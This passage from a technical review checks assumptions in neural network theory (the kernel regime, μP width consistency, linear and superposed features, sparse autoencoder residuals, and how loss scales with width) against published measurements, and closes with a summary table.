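Depth can also break the kernel approximation. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that in a random ReLU network, the kernel's standard deviation and its average change at the first training step both grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. So if depth and width grow together, the kernel stays random and changes during training, however large the network is.

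Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found that the exponential growth occurs when the starting weights are at or above the size most people use for ReLU networks, but not when they are smaller. A deep network's kernel can stay constant during training only with the smaller weights. Other architectures may be more sensitive to depth. According to *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026), the effects in linear recurrent networks persist even when depth grows only as the square root of width.

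Language models are wide for their depth. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) estimates that the best width for one family of models is about 64 times the number of layers, and several other families have similar proportions. A depth-to-width ratio of $1/64$ would make the exponential effect small if the theorem carried over to transformers, which have attention and skip connections.

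The learning rate and the loss probably matter more. For a network of width $m$ with standard starting weights and one learning rate for all layers, infinite-width theory predicts that features stop changing if the learning rate shrinks as $1/m$, and that training becomes unstable if it shrinks more slowly. In practice, the best learning rates often shrink only as about $1/\sqrt m$, yet training is stable. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) explains why for fully connected networks. It proves that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the raw outputs can grow without limit while the activations and gradients stay stable. The hidden layers then keep learning features at any width. With squared error, training diverges at the same learning rate.

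Many kernel theorems assume squared error because it gives exact formulas. Haas and colleagues' result suggests that this choice also affects whether a wide network ends up in the kernel regime.

### Do wide networks agree with each other?

The maximal update parameterization (μP) is a set of rules for choosing each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that hidden activations change by a similar amount at every width. It extends the mean-field regime to deep networks. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths this way. Image networks behaved almost identically once they were wider than about 128 channels on an easy dataset and about 512 on ImageNet. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000. At these widths, the networks had similar losses, predictions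 on individual examples, hidden representations and attention patterns.

On the harder tasks, narrower networks fell behind wider ones as training continued, and averaging several narrow networks didn't close the gap. When the researchers repeated the training data many times, performance on that data didn't converge at any width they tried. They also had to use their widest network as a stand-in for the infinite limit, so the agreement shows directly that finite networks approach each other, but only indirectly that they approach the limit in the theorems.

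The same experiments tested the Gaussian approximation that cumulant methods start from. Before training, the signals entering the neurons were close to Gaussian. After training, they were clearly non-Gaussian in the last block of an image network but still nearly Gaussian in a transformer. A histogram of single signals can't show dependence among several neurons, and that dependence may be the harder problem for cumulant methods.

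The theory explaining μP's success assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs better than random weights do, by a factor of $\sqrt m$. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor in LLaMA-type language models and found that it soon fell to about 1 regardless of width. For the rest of training, weight decay kept the relative changes in activations similar across widths.

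Haas and colleagues, by contrast, found that alignment barely depended on width even after about 2,000 batches. They measured each update's effect relative to the largest effect it could have on any input, whereas Kosson and colleagues measured the effect relative to the update's overall size. Kosson and colleagues' measure also falls when an update spreads over more directions, so the two findings may not conflict.

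Depth needs its own scaling rule. Suppose a network with $L$ layers multiplies each layer's contribution by $1/L^\alpha$. *Don't be lazy* (2025) calculates that the nonlinear part of a layer's change during training is then about $L^{\alpha-1}$ times the linear part. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and 64 layers, this ratio is one eighth, so each layer becomes nearly lazy even if the network is scaled correctly for width. Only $\alpha=1$ avoids this. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) uses a rule of this kind and reports stable feature sizes in language models with widths up to 4,096 and depths up to 256.

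### Is each feature a single direction?

Language models certainly store some things along overlapping directions. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each has its own output direction in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that none of these directions had shrunk to zero in four model families. The evidence that internal concepts overlap is less direct. Shi and colleagues note that neurons responding to several unrelated things, which are often cited as evidence, also arise when features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons.

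Representing some quantities takes more than one direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models arrange months and days of the week in circles, where each position takes two coordinates, and whole numbers along a helix.

This may be less of a problem for the linear model than it seems. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say where one US city lies relative to another, for example north-west. Two linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on, explaining 98% of the variance. Keeping only the directions for these coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. The network therefore represented the cities' locations with two ordinary linear features.

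Two linear features, a sine and a cosine, can likewise describe a circle. But these features are not sparse, because both are non-zero at almost every angle, and they are not independent, because each determines the other up to sign.

### What sparse dictionaries leave out

The SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained normally on Gemma-2-2B left 15% of the variance unexplained. Nelson and colleagues found a typical error of 0.4 for Pythia-160M activations of length 1, which is 16% of the squared length. These errors could come from rare features that the SAE hasn't learned, values that a sparsity penalty has made too small, curved structure, or noise. The percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributes, so it doesn't measure how much of a layer is nonlinear.

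A small remainder doesn't confirm the linear model either. Suppose an activation can lie anywhere on a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with 12 evenly spaced directions that fire one at a time. The nearest direction is never more than 15° away, and on average only 2.3% of the squared length is left over. The SAE would fit closely, but it would split one angle into 12 separate features. Even random directions explained 57% of the variance in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

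### How sparse and how correlated?

Counting the features active on an input requires knowing what the features are. Sparse autoencoders don't provide an independent count, because the researcher's settings determine how many of their units are active.

Token frequencies are easier to measure than the frequencies of internal features. Liu and colleagues found that a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in four text datasets, so the thousandth most common token appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. If internal features follow a similar pattern, theorems that assume roughly equal frequencies are a poor match for real data.

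Correlation changes the geometry as well. Prieto and colleagues studied it in a small autoencoder whose true features are known. Each input records which of 10,000 words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. The network compresses this list into $m$ numbers and reconstructs feature $i$ as

$$\hat f_i=\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i^\top w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big).$$

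Interference, the total contribution of other features to a feature's reconstruction, can help if the features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value and share one dimension, with $w_1=w_2=1/\sqrt2$. Half of each reconstruction then comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature, and the two halves add up to exactly the right value.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. More generally, when $d$ features vary within only $m$ dimensions, a network can reconstruct them all with a total squared weight of $m$. Storing each feature at full strength and filtering out the interference requires a total of about $d$. Weight decay therefore favours arrangements in which features help reconstruct each other.

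With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. The months formed a circle because January appears more often with December and February than with August. "December" also helped reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in real text the network explained more than half of the word's variance. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

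Both kinds of superposition occurred in the same network. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5 for counting a word as readable, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group.

The months can form a circle because of how often they occur together, but the city network learned its map even though no pair of cities appeared more than once. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape follows the features' co-occurrence before interpreting it. Their autoencoder is far simpler than a language model and treats words as the features, so it shows how realistic correlations can affect the directions, but not how strongly a language model's internal features are correlated.

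If related features point in similar directions and occur together, their contributions to a reading tend to add up rather than cancel as they do in the average-case theorems.

### Loss against width

If superposition limits a language model, its loss should fall roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. This is because many well-spread directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of about $1/m$, and interference causes a squared error of that order. Liu and colleagues saw this scaling in toy autoencoders that represented all their features, for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the autoencoders represented only the most common features, how fast the loss fell depended on the feature frequencies.

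They then fitted

$$\text{loss}=\frac{C}{m^a}+\text{constant}$$

to OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. The constant could differ for each pairing of model family and text dataset. With 16 such constants plus $C$ and $a$, the fit had 18 adjustable numbers. The result was $a=0.91\pm0.04$, close to the predicted value of 1 but about two standard errors below it.

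This confirms that loss falls almost in inverse proportion to width in these families, but it doesn't establish that interference is the reason, because averaging many independent errors also gives a $1/m$ law. Liu and colleagues mention earlier theories of this kind. They also found that squared overlaps between the models' token directions fall roughly as $1/m$, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. But random directions have an average squared overlap of exactly $1/m$, so an untrained model would show the same trend.

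Depth also complicates the fit, because larger models usually have more layers. The number of weights in these families grows roughly as $m^{2.5}$. Since a transformer has about $12m^2$ weights per layer, its depth must grow roughly as $\sqrt m$. An error that falls as one over depth would then look like $1/\sqrt m$ in the fit and pull $a$ below 1.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the effects of width and depth using about 200 results from the Chinchilla models. They found an exponent of $0.98\pm0.08$ for width and a much less certain $1.2\pm0.3$ for depth. This fit assumes that width and depth contribute separate terms that are added together. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) compares 152 model shapes within 12 fixed parameter budgets, but within each budget a wider model must also be shallower.

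Superposition doesn't always lead to an exponent of 1. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) measured $1.30\pm0.01$ in a different toy model. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the loss falls as $1/m$ only above a critical width, where every feature has a direction. Below that width, some features are barely represented, and the loss depends only weakly on width.

The language-model fit also treats tokens as the features, so it provides evidence about the output layer but little about whether concepts inside the network are sparse, linear or recoverable.

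| Assumption | Best measurement | Size of departure | Where the measurement relies on an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel stays fixed | Fort and colleagues: the learned kernel outperforms the starting one by a factor of three | Large | Small image networks stand in for large models |
| Depth is small relative to width | Liu and Gore: about 1 layer per 64 dimensions | Small | The theorem giving the ratio its meaning covers plain ReLU networks |
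| Finite networks behave like the infinite feature-learning limit | Vyas and colleagues: agreement from widths of about 128 to 4,000, depending on the task | Small at first, growing with training on hard tasks | The widest network stands in for the limit |
| Signals into neurons are Gaussian | Vyas and colleagues: histograms after training | Clear in an image network, slight in a transformer | Ignores dependence between neurons |
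| Each feature is one direction | Circles and a helix in language models, cited by Prieto and colleagues | Real, but of unknown extent | Several linear features can form the same shapes |
| Activations are sparse sums of directions | SAEs by Korznikov and colleagues and by Nelson and colleagues | About 15% unexplained | SAEs can fit curved structure with many directions |
| Few features are active at once | Active units in SAEs | Unknown | The researcher sets the number |
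| Features are equally common | Liu and colleagues: token frequency falls in proportion to rank | Large | Treats tokens as features |
| Features are unrelated | Prieto and colleagues: context improves "Beatles" in 81% of samples | Large for words | Treats words as features, in a toy network |
| Interference makes loss fall as $1/m$ | Liu and colleagues: exponent $0.91\pm0.04$ | Small | Treats tokens as features and lets depth vary with width |
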